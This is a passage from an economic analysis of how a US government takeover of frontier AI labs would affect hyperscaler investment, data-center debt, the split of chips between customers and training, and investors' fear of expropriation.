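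In June, Fortune (2026) estimated Amazon's stake in Anthropic at $135 to $160 billion and Google's at roughly 14 percent of the company, which was then worth $965 billion. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports a 12 percent cap on Amazon's stake, so the percentage behind Fortune's estimate for Amazon may be too high. At November's sale price, 12 percent would be worth $180 billion, and Google's share would be worth up to $210 billion. The three companies' holdings therefore total about $480 billion to $700 billion, close to what the four hyperscalers will spend on capital expenditure in 2026.

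The cloud companies' stakes in the labs pay for almost no construction today. When the stakes rise in value, Amazon or Alphabet reports a higher profit but receives no cash until it sells. Alphabet recorded an $8.7 billion loss on its shareholdings in the third quarter, and its cash flow was unaffected. The stakes matter more as a reserve that a company short of cash could sell or borrow against. They also give the cloud companies a second reason to build for the labs, because they gain from the labs' growth as well as from the labs' payments for computing. Nationalization without compensation would wipe out this reserve, while full compensation would turn it into cash that might even help pay for data centers.

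The holdings give the cloud companies little say over what happens. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of non-voting shares held mainly by its business partners.

### Would other customers take the capacity?

The main reason to think a takeover would do little harm is that other customers are waiting, as Microsoft's unmet demand suggests. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told investors that the company installs an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that customers take up the capacity almost as fast (D'Innocenzio 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). Oracle's managers say they can move computing capacity from one client to another within hours, according to *Oracle's $300B OpenAI Deal and $523B RPO Expose Future AI Oversupply Risk*.

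Much of this demand comes from users other than OpenAI and Anthropic. Epoch AI lists smaller model developers, open-weight models (which anyone can download and run), image and audio generation, biology, and the systems that recommend posts and advertisements. Few of these users would stop using computing power if the government took over a lab.

Other customers, however, rent the chips to run the labs' models. Amazon's Bedrock service lets businesses run AI models on AWS, and large American companies are spending nearly seven times as much on it as they did a year ago. It recently added models from OpenAI and Anthropic, xAI's Grok, and open-weight models from the Chinese developers Moonshot AI and Z.ai. A bank that runs Claude on Bedrock is Amazon's customer, but if the state withdrew Claude from sale, the bank would have to switch to another model or would no longer need the chips. Jassy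 also says that customers who spend more on AI buy more ordinary computing and storage, so Amazon would lose some of that business too.

Many customers of the nationalized labs would probably switch to other models. Amazon CEO Andy Jassy expects six to eight comparable frontier models within two or three years, with most companies using several. If Google DeepMind stayed private, its Gemini models would be an obvious replacement, and Alphabet might build more computing capacity to serve the new customers. It would have more reason to build if the state reserved the labs' rented chips for training, because private customers would then compete for a smaller supply.

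If the state gave the chips back instead, cloud companies could rent them all out and still have less reason to build. Epoch AI reported in May that the price of renting an AI chip had risen about 30 percent in 2026, and considered OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely cause. Suppose that after such a rise, a company earned $1.3 billion a year from renting out $6 billion of servers that last six years. If the rent fell back to $1 billion a year, it would cover only the purchase price, and the company would be foolish to order more servers at the same price even if every chip were rented out.

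### Three possible takeovers

The loss of investment depends on how much of the hyperscalers' building is for the two independent labs, OpenAI and Anthropic. Epoch AI's figures suggest that these labs had 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI capacity at the end of 2025. If their capacity quadruples in a year while the world's triples, they would take 23 to 30 percent of the new capacity. Their share of the four hyperscalers' capital expenditure would be smaller, closer to a fifth or a quarter, because some of that money goes to warehouses and ordinary servers.

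An estimate based on order books is higher. The labs account for about two fifths of contracted cloud revenue, but Meta, with almost a fifth of the four companies' capital expenditure, builds mainly for itself. Adjusting for Meta brings the labs' share of the four companies' spending to about a third. A reasonable range is therefore a fifth to a third, or $200 to $330 billion of the $1 trillion that Fitzgerald expects the companies to spend in 2027.

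The table applies this range to three takeovers. It assumes that other uses would replace between a quarter and three quarters of any building that lost its original customer, a judgment based on the mixed evidence above. It counts only the direct loss of customers and leaves out lenders' reactions, fear of further takeovers and any new public money.

| What the state does | Share of hyperscaler capex lost | Loss from a $1 trillion annual total |
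|---|---|---|
| Takes OpenAI and Anthropic, keeps selling their models and honors their cloud contracts | 0–5% | $0–50 billion |
| Takes both labs, ends commercial sales and orders no new capacity | 5–25% | $50–250 billion |
| Does the same, and also takes Google DeepMind and Meta's lab | 10–40% | $100–400 billion |

Even if contracts were honored and sales continued, the cloud companies might hesitate to build more than the contracts guarantee. About a third of Anthropic's contract value is not classed as non-cancelable. If OpenAI's contracts are similar, and suppliers dropped half of the construction not backed by a firm commitment, the loss would be 3 to 5 percent.

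Ending commercial sales would do more harm because the chips that had served customers could be used for training, and the state could go a long time without ordering more. It could make every minimum payment, keeping existing data centers solvent, even as new orders stopped. Taxpayers would have to fund those payments because the labs would no longer have revenue from customers. If the state did order more capacity for training, the loss would be smaller, but taxpayers would fund that too.

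Nationalizing DeepMind and Meta's lab as well would directly affect companies that build data centers. Alphabet and Meta account for about 46 percent of the four hyperscalers' forecast capital expenditure in 2026. Epoch AI's rough guess is that their labs use half of their computing power, which would tie another 23 percent of the total to nationalized labs. Both companies would still want chips for advertising, and Alphabet would also want them for its cloud customers.

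The range for this last takeover may still be too low. Customers who lost Claude and ChatGPT could no longer turn to Gemini, so fewer of them would find a good replacement. Alphabet would also lose models that help its main business, unless the state let Google keep using them. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, credits AI with the fastest growth in search queries in five years, and the Gemini app has a billion users. Losing the models could weaken the advertising profits that pay for data centers. Taking only OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, would remove two of Google's strongest competitors.

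The cuts would take time in any of these takeovers. Alphabet alone has $924.4 billion of purchase commitments, including for chips, servers and electricity, and $130.5 billion of data-center and energy leases that haven't started. It has also guaranteed $98.5 billion of other companies' obligations for data centers and power equipment, so if a tenant elsewhere failed, Alphabet could have to pay just as its own rental income was falling.

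## What would a takeover do to data-center debt?

A takeover would affect lenders mainly through the rent. Many data centers belong to companies that exist only to own one site and that borrow most of its cost against a tenant's promise to pay. If the state took over the tenant, or the tenant's largest customer, lenders would need to know whether the rent would still be paid and with whose money.

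### How Meta financed Hyperion

Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana set a record for this kind of borrowing, and *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) describes the deal. Meta owned the whole project until October 2025, when it sold 80 percent to the private credit firm Blue Owl for about $2.5 billion. Their joint venture, Beignet, then sold $27 billion of bonds. The project was worth about $30 billion, so lenders supplied roughly 90 percent of the money. Because Beignet is legally separate, its debts are not Meta's, and a Meta bankruptcy would not automatically include the campus.

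Meta, the only tenant, has agreed to five consecutive four-year leases, from 2029, when the campus should open, to 2049, when the bonds mature. At each renewal it can give up some or all of the campus. The owners would then sell that part, and Meta would have to pay the shortfall if it sold for less than a guaranteed minimum. This promise, called a residual value guarantee, means lenders depend on Meta's credit whether it stays or leaves. The rating agency S&P gave the bonds an A+, one notch below Meta's own rating.

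The bonds yielded 6.58 percent, at least a percentage point more than Meta would probably have paid to borrow directly. Meta pays the extra interest, more than $5 billion over the life of the bonds, through higher rent, and in return keeps the debt off its balance sheet. Schmedders (2026), in *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis*, cites Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate that the venture will have only $1.12 of cash for every $1 of debt payments. If that cash fell by more than about 11 percent, the venture could not pay lenders in full without help.

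The $30 billion probably covers little more than buildings and power. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a 200-megawatt AI campus needs $2.6 billion for these and $5.6 billion for chips and other equipment. Hyperion is ten times that size, which implies about $26 billion for buildings and power and $56 billion for equipment. Large technology companies mostly buy the equipment with their own money, while outside lenders pay for the buildings and power.

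Loans secured by chips carry a different risk. A building with a grid connection can serve new tenants for decades, but faster chips displace older ones every two or three years, and nobody yet knows what a used chip is worth, according to the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business. The lender therefore needs customers' payments to cover most of the loan while the chips are still valuable. One of CoreWeave's loans runs about 24 months longer than the average customer contract behind it, Schmedders notes, so repayment depends partly on finding new customers. Nvidia has promised to buy CoreWeave's unsold capacity until 2032. Chipmakers also often guarantee the resale value of chips used as collateral, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai, so they bear part of the lender's risk.

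### Who has lent the money

The Federal Reserve estimated in November 2026 that publicly traded debt tied to advanced computing exceeded $1.1 trillion, according to *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026). That figure excludes private loans, which the Fed says make the total hard to measure. The table combines the Fed's figures with Morgan Stanley forecasts cited by Van Nieuwerburgh and a figure for CoreWeave from Slashdot's *CoreWeave's Debt Stress Tests Private Credit's AI Financing Boom* (2026).

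| Type of debt | Indication of size | Typical lenders | Main source of repayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large technology companies' own debt | About $800 billion at seven companies, for all purposes | Bond funds, including index funds | Profits of the whole company |
| Private credit | $800 billion of new lending forecast for 2025–2028 | Credit funds and life insurers | Rent from one site or contract |
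| High-yield debt (from borrowers with weak credit ratings) | CoreWeave owes about $50 billion, including its private loans | High-yield bond funds and credit funds | Payments from a few customers |
| Asset-backed and other structured debt | $150 billion of new lending forecast for 2025–2028 | Insurers and debt funds | Rents or loan payments, packaged and resold |

These rows overlap, so they can't be added together, and they don't show a change in who is borrowing. Morgan Stanley's 2025 forecast expected only about $200 billion of ordinary corporate debt over four years. By October 2026, the Fed had counted more than $680 billion of new debt for advanced computing that year, most of it from technology companies with strong credit ratings. The definitions differ, but the big companies have clearly borrowed far more in their own names than Morgan Stanley expected. That makes the debt less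 vulnerable to a lab takeover, since a lender to Amazon can also count on its retail and advertising profits.

Those companies have made other promises that don't count as debt. Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle have signed more than $1 trillion of leases that haven't started. They have also made more than $2 trillion of guarantees and take-or-pay commitments (a take-or-pay customer pays whether or not it uses what it ordered). The Fed warns against comparing these sums directly with debt, because they are maximum amounts spread over many years. But landlords show these commitments to lenders when they borrow to build.

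High-yield bond funds, life insurers, and business development companies (funds that lend to businesses and sell shares to investors) hold the riskier parts of the landlords' debt. The largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to big technology firms, data-center developers, private credit vehicles, and the utilities that supply power.

### The strain of autumn 2026

CoreWeave sold bonds in June 2026 at a yield of 9.675 percent. By mid-October investors were demanding about 15 percent, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026). Reuters, as quoted by Slashdot, described the bonds as distressed, meaning they were priced for a serious risk of default. Insuring $10 million of CoreWeave's debt cost about $1.2 million a year. If lenders expected to recover 40 percent after a default, that price would imply roughly a one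 in five chance of default each year, though part of the price is compensation for taking the risk.

Higher yields raise the cost of computing. A company that borrowed $6 billion for servers and repaid it in equal installments over six years would pay $1.36 billion a year at 9.675 percent and $1.59 billion at 15 percent. It would have to charge about 16 percent more just to cover the loan payments.

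Borrowing costs rose for other companies too. The average yield on American high-yield bonds reached 8.41 percent, the highest in 18 months, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave’s High-Yield Bond Yield Reaches 15% as Borrowing Costs Rise* (2026). Pimco, one of the world's largest bond investors, had put $18 billion into Hyperion's debt and $10 billion into an Oracle data center. By late October it had sold about half of each, Schmedders reports. When S&P lowered its outlook on Meta to negative, it did the same for Hyperion's debt and for the bonds financing a Meta campus in Texas. Investors were taking more money out of business development companies than they put in, even though the companies were limiting withdrawals. The Fed had warned in May that such withdrawals could reduce lending to some borrowers, according to Gulf Times' *Fed sees private credit redemptions as ‘manageable’ risks*.

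Lenders were still lending, however. James Martin, a credit strategist at the bank SMBC, said that "there is still a price" for projects further from completion, but that investors wanted more compensation. Across the wider corporate bond market, the Fed found that the extra yield over government debt was still below its long-run median, having barely changed for strong borrowers and risen only slightly for weak ones. The French bank BNP expected a glut of debt, but in September it forecast that the extra yield for strong borrowers would rise by only 0.06 or 0.07 percentage points by the end of the year, according to The Next Web's *BNP says AI borrowing will end the credit bull market*. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concluded in August, based on Anthropic's example, that a shortage of finance was unlikely to be the first thing to slow frontier computing.

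Private lending could therefore shrink without any takeover, though the evidence is much stronger for neoclouds and unfinished projects than for hyperscalers. Any estimate of the harm from nationalization has to use that weaker market as its baseline. Suppose lenders would put $500 billion into AI in a calm year, $400 billion in a nervous one, and $350 billion if a takeover happened in the nervous year. The takeover would have reduced lending by $50 billion, but comparing against the calm year would put the loss at $150 billion. A nervous market may also react more sharply to bad news, so the additional loss from a takeover could still be large.

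### If the state takes the tenant

Most landlords don't rely on a lab's promise to pay. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had a public credit rating in March 2026, and Van Nieuwerburgh says they in effect rent the cloud companies' creditworthiness. The asset manager Ares leases data centers to hyperscalers for 12 to 15 years with no right to terminate, according to EconoTimes' *Asset Managers Emphasize Long Leases as AI Data-Center Credit Risks Draw Scrutiny* (2026). Its rival Blackstone says 96 percent of the companies it deals with in data centers have investment-grade ratings. If the government took Anthropic and stopped paying Amazon, Amazon would still owe its own landlords the full rent.

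Lenders are more exposed when a neocloud or landlord depends directly on the lab. The Anthropic Direct program, in which the lab itself leases chips, is moving more of the risk into such arrangements.

| What the state does with the lab's contracts | A hyperscaler stands between the lab and the lender | The lender depends on the lab's payments |
|---|---|---|
| Honors them | The lender receives the usual rent | The lender receives the usual rent |
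| Forces down the price | The hyperscaler takes the loss | A cut of a little over a tenth could cause a default if the margin is as thin as Hyperion's |
| Ends them | The hyperscaler still owes rent, but may not renew | The lender must rely on a new customer, a guarantee, or the sale of chips and buildings |

At Hyperion, some of the damage might appear slowly. If the state took Meta's AI lab but left the rest of Meta alone, Meta would still have to pay the rent. But it would have less use for the campus and could leave at the first lease renewal, in 2033. Bondholders would then depend on the campus's sale price and Meta's guarantee. Lenders to the next campus would anticipate this and might ask for a longer lease before lending.

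The effect of a takeover on data-center debt depends on the loan contracts as well as the leases. A change-of-control clause may let lenders demand early repayment when somebody takes over the borrower. If a lab only rents the data center, its takeover would not normally trigger such a clause in the landlord's loan unless the contract named the lab. If the lab has issued its own bonds, the holders can often sell them back for 101 percent of face value after a change of control, usually on condition that the credit rating also falls. A six-year bond that pays 9.675 percent trades at about 80 cents on the dollar when investors want a 15 percent yield, so its owners would gladly accept 101, and the state would have to find the cash immediately.

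One default could trigger others. A missed payment usually lets the lender demand the whole loan at once, and a cross-default clause gives the borrower's other lenders the same right. A neocloud that lost one large customer could therefore have to repay several loans at once, including loans for data centers whose customers were still paying.

Even a borrower that receives every rent payment may need a new loan. Developers commonly build with short-term loans and replace them with longer ones once the building opens. The rating agency Moody's warns that a large volume of loans, in AI and other industries, falls due between 2027 and 2029. It adds that delays in construction or power connections can postpone revenue and make refinancing harder. If a takeover happened in those years, borrowers would have to find lenders willing to take a risk on the government's plans. If the interest rate on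 a $10 billion loan rose from 8 to 12 percent, the borrower would owe another $400 million a year. Hyperion's owners avoid this problem because their bonds last until 2049, and *Where Are They Now?* (2026), published in the real-estate journal PREA Quarterly, found that similar bond sales had postponed many repayments.

### When a government tenant makes the debt safer

Lenders might welcome a takeover if the US Treasury guaranteed the rent, because a promise from the Treasury is worth more than one from a lab that still loses money. In the server example above, if the guarantee lowered the interest rate from 15 percent to 6.58 percent, the rate on Hyperion's bonds, the yearly payment would fall from $1.59 billion to $1.24 billion. The same budget could then pay for about 28 percent more servers. The gain would be smaller for Amazon or Microsoft, which already borrow at low rates.

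A guarantee would also be most useful when private lenders are pulling back. A developer that couldn't otherwise refinance its construction loan in 2028 might be able to do so with a federal lease. Taxpayers would then bear the risk, including the risk that the chips become obsolete before the lease ends.

If the government bought all of a lab's shares, lenders would still have no automatic claim on the Treasury. Federal agencies generally can't commit money that Congress hasn't provided. Standard federal contracts also let the government cancel for its own convenience, paying for work already done but not for the supplier's expected future profits. Such a contract is a poor substitute for the 15 to 20 years of rent that Blue Owl and Blackstone usually secure. To make the debt safer, the government would need to sign a firm lease of similar length or have Congress back the existing one.

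A takeover would make the debt riskier if it ended commercial sales without such backing. Anthropic could pay its bills from savings for a while, unless the state used the money for something else. OpenAI would run short sooner. Lenders would raise their rates or refuse new loans before anyone missed a payment.

Lenders might also pull back from projects that had no connection to either lab. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, warned in November that complex financing can worsen a sell-off because "it is hard to know where risk resides", Lichtenberg reports. A life insurer may own technology shares, part of a private loan and some real-estate debt, then discover that all three depend on the same few customers. The government could limit the pullback by stating on the day of a takeover which contracts it would honor and who would pay. Otherwise, every lender whose borrower has a lab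 as a customer would have to allow for the chance that the contract behind its loan would be cancelled.

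## What is gained and lost by moving chips from customers to training?

A nationalized lab that stopped selling its models would lose the revenue from its customers, but it would free the chips that had served them. The state could use those chips for training and research without waiting for a new data center. How much compute this would add depends on how many of the lab's chips serve customers.

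### How labs divide their chips

The best evidence concerns OpenAI. In *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), Epoch AI concluded from reported figures that OpenAI split its 2025 computing about evenly between serving users and research, which includes training. In 2024, a larger share had gone to research.

Spending figures suggest that serving customers takes roughly 40 to 50 percent of OpenAI's computing budget. The research firm Sacra puts OpenAI's serving costs at $8.4 billion in 2025, about half of its reported $16 billion cloud bill. TechSpot reports that OpenAI's cost of revenue that year was $7.5 billion and that $10.59 billion of its research spending went to Microsoft. If all the cost of revenue was for serving and all the research spending was for computing, serving took 41 percent of the total. An Epoch AI analysis of the finances of GPT-5, an earlier OpenAI model, used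 40 percent.

OpenAI's plans imply that a smaller share of its compute will go to serving customers from 2026. The Decoder reports that the company expects to spend $665 billion on training and running models through 2030, including nearly $440 billion on training.

| Period | OpenAI's serving share | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about 31% | $1.8 billion of $5.8 billion in computing costs, as compiled by Epoch AI |
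| 2025 | 40–50% | Reported use and spending |
| 2026 | about 28% | Projected serving cost of $14.1 billion, out of a planned $50 billion |
| Through 2030 | about a third | What remains of the $665 billion after training |

The last two rows are forecasts, and a lab whose products sell better than expected may use more of its chips to serve customers. Anthropic has not published how it splits its computing between customers and training, and its computing bill covers both. A range of 30 to 50 percent is reasonable for both labs.

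### The one-time gain

If a share *s* of capacity serves users, research and training use the rest, 1 − *s*. Moving every chip to training multiplies training capacity by 1/(1 − *s*). For example, if half the chips serve users, the move doubles training capacity.

The time saved is how long the lab would otherwise need to grow by the same factor. If its capacity grows *g*-fold a year, that is log(1/(1 − *s*)) divided by log(*g*) years.

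| Share serving users | Training capacity multiplied by | Time saved at 4× growth a year | Time saved at 2.5× growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.43 | 3 months | 5 months |
| 40% | 1.67 | 4 months | 7 months |
| 50% | 2.00 | 6 months | 9 months |

Fourfold growth is OpenAI's recent pace. The slower rate comes from Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, which estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The labs' growth would slow toward roughly that rate once they could no longer take chips from other users. Because of that slowdown, moving the same share of chips from customers to training would save more time later in the decade.

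The state can move a lab's chips from customers to training only once. If half the chips serve users and capacity grows fourfold a year, an identical lab that kept its customers would reach the same training capacity six months later. The lab that moved its chips would stay ahead only if its own capacity kept growing as fast.

The state could get more computing for training by also taking the chips that cloud companies use to run the labs' models for their own customers. Epoch AI estimates that these chips might add 25 percent to OpenAI's computing. Taking them would increase training capacity 2.5-fold rather than twofold, but it would also take capacity away from the cloud companies.

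### What Anthropic would give up

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue comes to about $68 billion a year. Its power capacity is less certain. An OpenAI memo put it at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, while 22V Research (2026), which advises investors, put it at 2 gigawatts. Outside forecasts cited by Epoch AI put it at 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026. Steady growth between those points would give about 3.5 gigawatts in the middle of the third quarter.

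On that estimate, Anthropic earns about $19 billion a year for each gigawatt it uses. If half of its capacity serves customers, each gigawatt of serving capacity earns $39 billion. If only 30 percent does, it earns $65 billion. Both serving figures are somewhat too high because part of the revenue comes from machines run by cloud companies, which this count leaves out. If those machines add 25 percent to Anthropic's capacity, the $39 billion figure drops to about $26 billion.

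OpenAI earns less from its power, partly because many of its roughly one billion users pay nothing. The same method puts OpenAI at about 3.7 gigawatts and $11 billion a year per gigawatt. These figures also change quickly. Anthropic earned about 70 cents for each dollar it spent on computing in the last quarter of 2025, according to Tully, compared with $1.72 in the third quarter of 2026.

If half of Anthropic's computing serves customers, that half costs about $4.9 billion a quarter and brings in $17 billion. If an owner could rent the same amount of computing elsewhere, paying three times the usual price would be better than giving up the customers. Anthropic has already paid extra for short-term computing, and Sacra's *Anthropic* reports that the company blamed its lower third-quarter margin mainly on $5 billion of it. Moving chips away from customers therefore makes sense only if there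 are no more to rent, or if the state values a few months' lead more than tens of billions of dollars a year.

The revenue also helps pay for future construction. 22V Research expects Anthropic to have more than 30 gigawatts by the end of the decade, though it warns that the timing is imprecise. At Van Nieuwerburgh's construction costs, which work out to $41 billion per gigawatt, growing from 5.5 to 30 gigawatts would cost about $1 trillion. Anthropic now pays roughly $11 billion a year per gigawatt for computing. At that price, 30 gigawatts would cost about $340 billion a year, and without customers, taxpayers would have to pay all of it.

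Customers also give the lab information about its models. When a programmer rejects a change Claude made to their code, the lab can learn where the model fails. Nobody has published a good estimate of what this feedback is worth. The lab's own staff could replace some of it, since Epoch AI found that the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents had recently been doubling about every month. But their work would reveal little about how a model handles an insurance claim. This gap would matter less to a program meant to automate AI research than to one meant to improve public services.

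### Moving only some of the chips

A state could keep the customers who pay the most and move only a fraction *m* of the serving chips to training. This would multiply training capacity by 1 + *m* × *s*/(1 − *s*), where *s* is the share of chips that initially serve customers.

Anthropic's revenue is concentrated enough to make this attractive. Its 11,900 largest customers, each worth at least $100,000 a year, brought in 74 percent of its revenue over the past twelve months, and about 40 million smaller customers brought in the rest. The five largest brought in 21 percent of third-quarter revenue. The table assumes that customers use computing in proportion to what they pay and that capacity would otherwise grow fourfold a year.

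| What the state does | Gain if 50% of chips serve users | Gain if 30% do | Yearly revenue lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ends all sales | 2.00× (6 months) | 1.43× (3 months) | $68 billion |
| Keeps only the five largest customers | 1.79× (5 months) | 1.34× (2.5 months) | $54 billion |
| Keeps only the 11,900 largest customers | 1.26× (2 months) | 1.11× (1 month) | $18 billion |
| Keeps all current serving chips in use, but gives every new chip to training | 1.75× after one year (5 months) | 1.32× after one year (2.5 months) | Future growth only |

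Dropping small customers may free more chips for training than the table suggests. Free users take up chips without paying, and a subscriber on a flat fee may use far more computing than the fee covers. If the smaller customers used half of the serving chips instead of 26 percent, dropping them would increase training capacity by half when *s* is 50 percent, for the same loss of revenue.

Freezing the number of serving chips looks better still for a state that can wait a year. The state would keep today's customers and get seven eighths of the training capacity that ending all sales would provide. Revenue might grow a little, because labs keep finding ways to serve more users with the same computing power. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. But some of that improvement came from newer chips, which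 would all go to training under this plan. The state would also have to pay for much of the fourfold growth, because sales would no longer rise fast enough to cover it.

Higher prices could recover some of the lost revenue. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found in June that demand for AI output appeared to be growing much faster than supply. If the state withdrew a quarter of the serving chips and raised prices by 20 percent, revenue would fall by only 10 percent, provided customers still bought all the remaining capacity. Competition would limit how far prices could rise. Anthropic cut prices enough to reduce its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, even though computing was scarce.

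### Can a serving chip train a model?

The same chip can often both train models and serve customers, but not equally well. A model writes its answer one small piece of text at a time, and each piece requires reading the whole model out of memory (PitchBook, 2026), so memory speed limits serving. A large training run needs fast arithmetic and very fast connections among thousands of chips in one place, while a lab can scatter its serving chips across many sites. OpenAI says that training, high-volume serving and always-on agents need different chips, software, networks and power. If serving chips were only half as useful for training, the doubling would shrink to a 50 percent gain, worth three and a half months instead of six.

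But much of the work of improving a model doesn't need one giant cluster. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* found that labs spend most of their research computing on work other than final training runs, such as experiments. Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and learns from its scores, also suits serving hardware because generating the attempts is much like answering customers. The state could give this work to the chips taken from customers and save the best-connected clusters for the largest run. It could instead enlarge that run without taking chips from customers by cutting back on experiments, but its researchers would then know less about how to design the run.

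Anthropic has software that assigns work to chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD across several cloud companies. Forlini reports that the software took years to build. A state that took over the lab would have this advantage only as long as it kept the engineers who understand the system.

### What could the state still sell?

Nationalized AI labs could keep earning revenue by selling access to their models. But a chip can't run models for customers and train a new one at the same time, so supporters of a takeover can't count both the full gain in training and the full income from sales.

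Secrecy would reduce sales even if the state set aside enough chips for customers. *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports that more than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old. Holding each new model back for six months would put most of that revenue at risk. Some customers would accept an older model, but they would have other choices. Open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones in mid-2026, according to Epoch AI, so a model that went on sale six months late could be worse than one that anyone can download.

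The state might sell a restricted version instead. Anthropic already does this with Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, which share the same underlying model. Fable is sold to the general public with stronger safeguards, while Mythos is available only to approved users in cybersecurity and the life sciences. This limits what customers can do with a model, but it doesn't stop a spy from stealing it. To prevent theft, the state might also bar cloud companies from running the models on their own machines. The cloud companies' customers would then have to buy directly from the state or go elsewhere.

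Export rules would exclude some foreign customers. Anthropic would lose about $6.8 billion a year for every tenth of its revenue that came from excluded buyers. Other customers might leave by choice. Sacra reports that Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, moved much of its AI spending to OpenAI after Anthropic began selling a competing legal product. A foreign bank might be just as reluctant to send confidential documents to a lab that the US government owned. A government with the best model could win back some of these customers, but only if it offered that model for sale.

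## Why does fear of a takeover deter investment?

The risk of a takeover can reduce spending on data centers even if none happens, because the government has less reason to keep investors happy once they have paid for the chips and buildings.

### A promise that is tempting to break

Suppose a government promises never to seize data centers, and companies believe it and build $100 billion worth. The data centers will now exist whether or not the government keeps its word, so seizing them looks like a way to get $100 billion of equipment for nothing. Companies that foresee this, which economists call a commitment problem, build less, and the government may end up with fewer data centers than if it had never had the power to seize any.

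Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that the problem can arise even when officials are well informed and want only what is best for society. In a simplified version of their mathematics, *x* is the amount companies invest, *p* is the policy the government adopts afterwards, and social welfare *S* depends on both. The full effect of a change in policy is

dS/dp = ∂S/∂p + (∂S/∂x)(dx/dp).

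Here ∂S/∂p is the direct effect of the policy, and the rest is its effect through investment, because companies chose *x* with a forecast of *p* in mind. Once companies have invested, *x* can't change. Officials who then pick the best policy for the current situation ignore the effect through investment, and everyone can predict that they will.

Patents show how a government can resist the temptation. Once an invention exists, society would gain from letting everybody copy it, but few people want to cancel patents on those grounds, because that would discourage future inventors. Kydland and Prescott's other example is a flood plain where the government would prefer that nobody lived. People build there anyway because they expect the government to protect their houses with levees. Similarly, cloud companies might build too many data centers if they expected the state to buy out the unprofitable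 ones.

### Bargaining after the plant is built

The economist Raymond Vernon described the same problem among oil and mining companies in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), and called it the obsolescing bargain. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) explains that a company can demand good terms before it invests, because it has skills the country lacks and could go elsewhere. Afterwards it can't move the mine, and local firms start to learn the business. The government can then raise taxes or take the mine, and is more likely to do so if profits turn out much higher than expected.

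The theory did worse when researchers tested it on manufacturers, especially in high technology. Eden and colleagues report that a company could protect itself by continuing to supply new technology that the government couldn't get elsewhere. In Mexico, foreign carmakers gained bargaining power after building their plants, because local suppliers came to depend on them.

An AI lab is more like those manufacturers than like a mine. Its models lose most of their commercial value within months unless the staff keep improving them, so a state that seized the lab and drove the staff away would soon be left with outdated models. A data center is more like a mine, since it can't leave the country and another operator could run it.

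*Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation* (Thomas and Worrall, working paper 1990, final version 1994) examines how much a company would invest if no court could enforce its agreement with a government. The government keeps the agreement only if future investment is worth more to it than what it could seize today. For example, suppose it can seize $100 billion now, after which nobody will ever invest again, or leave the companies alone and collect $15 billion a year in taxes. If it discounts the future at 10 percent a year, the taxes are worth $150 billion and it keeps the agreement. If it discounts at 20 percent, as a government in a crisis may well do, the taxes are worth only $75 billion and it seizes the assets.

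A government can more easily keep its promise not to seize a company's assets if the company always invests less, because there is less to take. Thomas and Worrall found that the company does better to start with low investment and postpone much of what it pays the government. As those payments come closer, the government has more to lose by breaking the agreement, so the company can safely invest more. Investment may eventually reach the level it would have had without the risk, but the early shortfall is unavoidable.

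This arrangement fails if everyone knows when the relationship will end. The government would seize everything in the final period, so nobody would invest then. With no later investment to lose, the government would also seize everything in the period before, and so on back to the start. AI may come close to this case, because officials who believed a lab was about to give their country a decisive military advantage might not care whether anyone would pay for the next data center.

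Companies can also protect themselves by investing in stages, so that they always have more investment to offer. Thomas and Worrall cite chemical firms that did this even though it made their plants less efficient. AI investors already build in stages for other reasons, so fear of a takeover might first show up as longer pauses between stages.

### How much value does the risk remove?

A short formula shows how takeover risk changes what an investor would pay for an asset. Suppose the asset is worth *V* and brings in cash *C* this year. Its owner needs a return of *r* on the money tied up in it. The asset, along with the cash it brings in, shrinks by a fraction *d* each year as it wears out or becomes obsolete. Each year there is also a chance *h* that the state takes the asset and pays a fraction *k* of its value, so the owner's expected loss from a takeover is *h*(1 − *k*)*V*. The cash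 has to cover all of this:

C = rV + dV + h(1 − k)V

Dividing by everything that multiplies *V* gives

**V = C/(r + d + h(1 − k)).**

An asset that earns $30 this year and depreciates by 20 percent a year is worth 30/0.30, or $100, to investors who require a 10 percent return and see no risk of a takeover. A 10 percent yearly chance of seizure without compensation lowers that to 30/0.40, or $75. If the state would pay 80 percent of the asset's value, it is worth about $94. With full compensation it is worth $100, however likely the takeover is.

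If the asset costs $100 to build, an investor who fears seizure without compensation will build it only if it earns at least $40 in its first year, up from $30 without that fear. If the investor expects 80 percent compensation, the minimum is $32. Fear of seizure therefore stops the least profitable projects first. A company would still build a $100 data center that earned $45 in its first year, because it would be worth about $113 even with the risk of uncompensated seizure, compared with $150 without the risk. More projects are that profitable while customers are taking up capacity as fast as cloud companies can install it.

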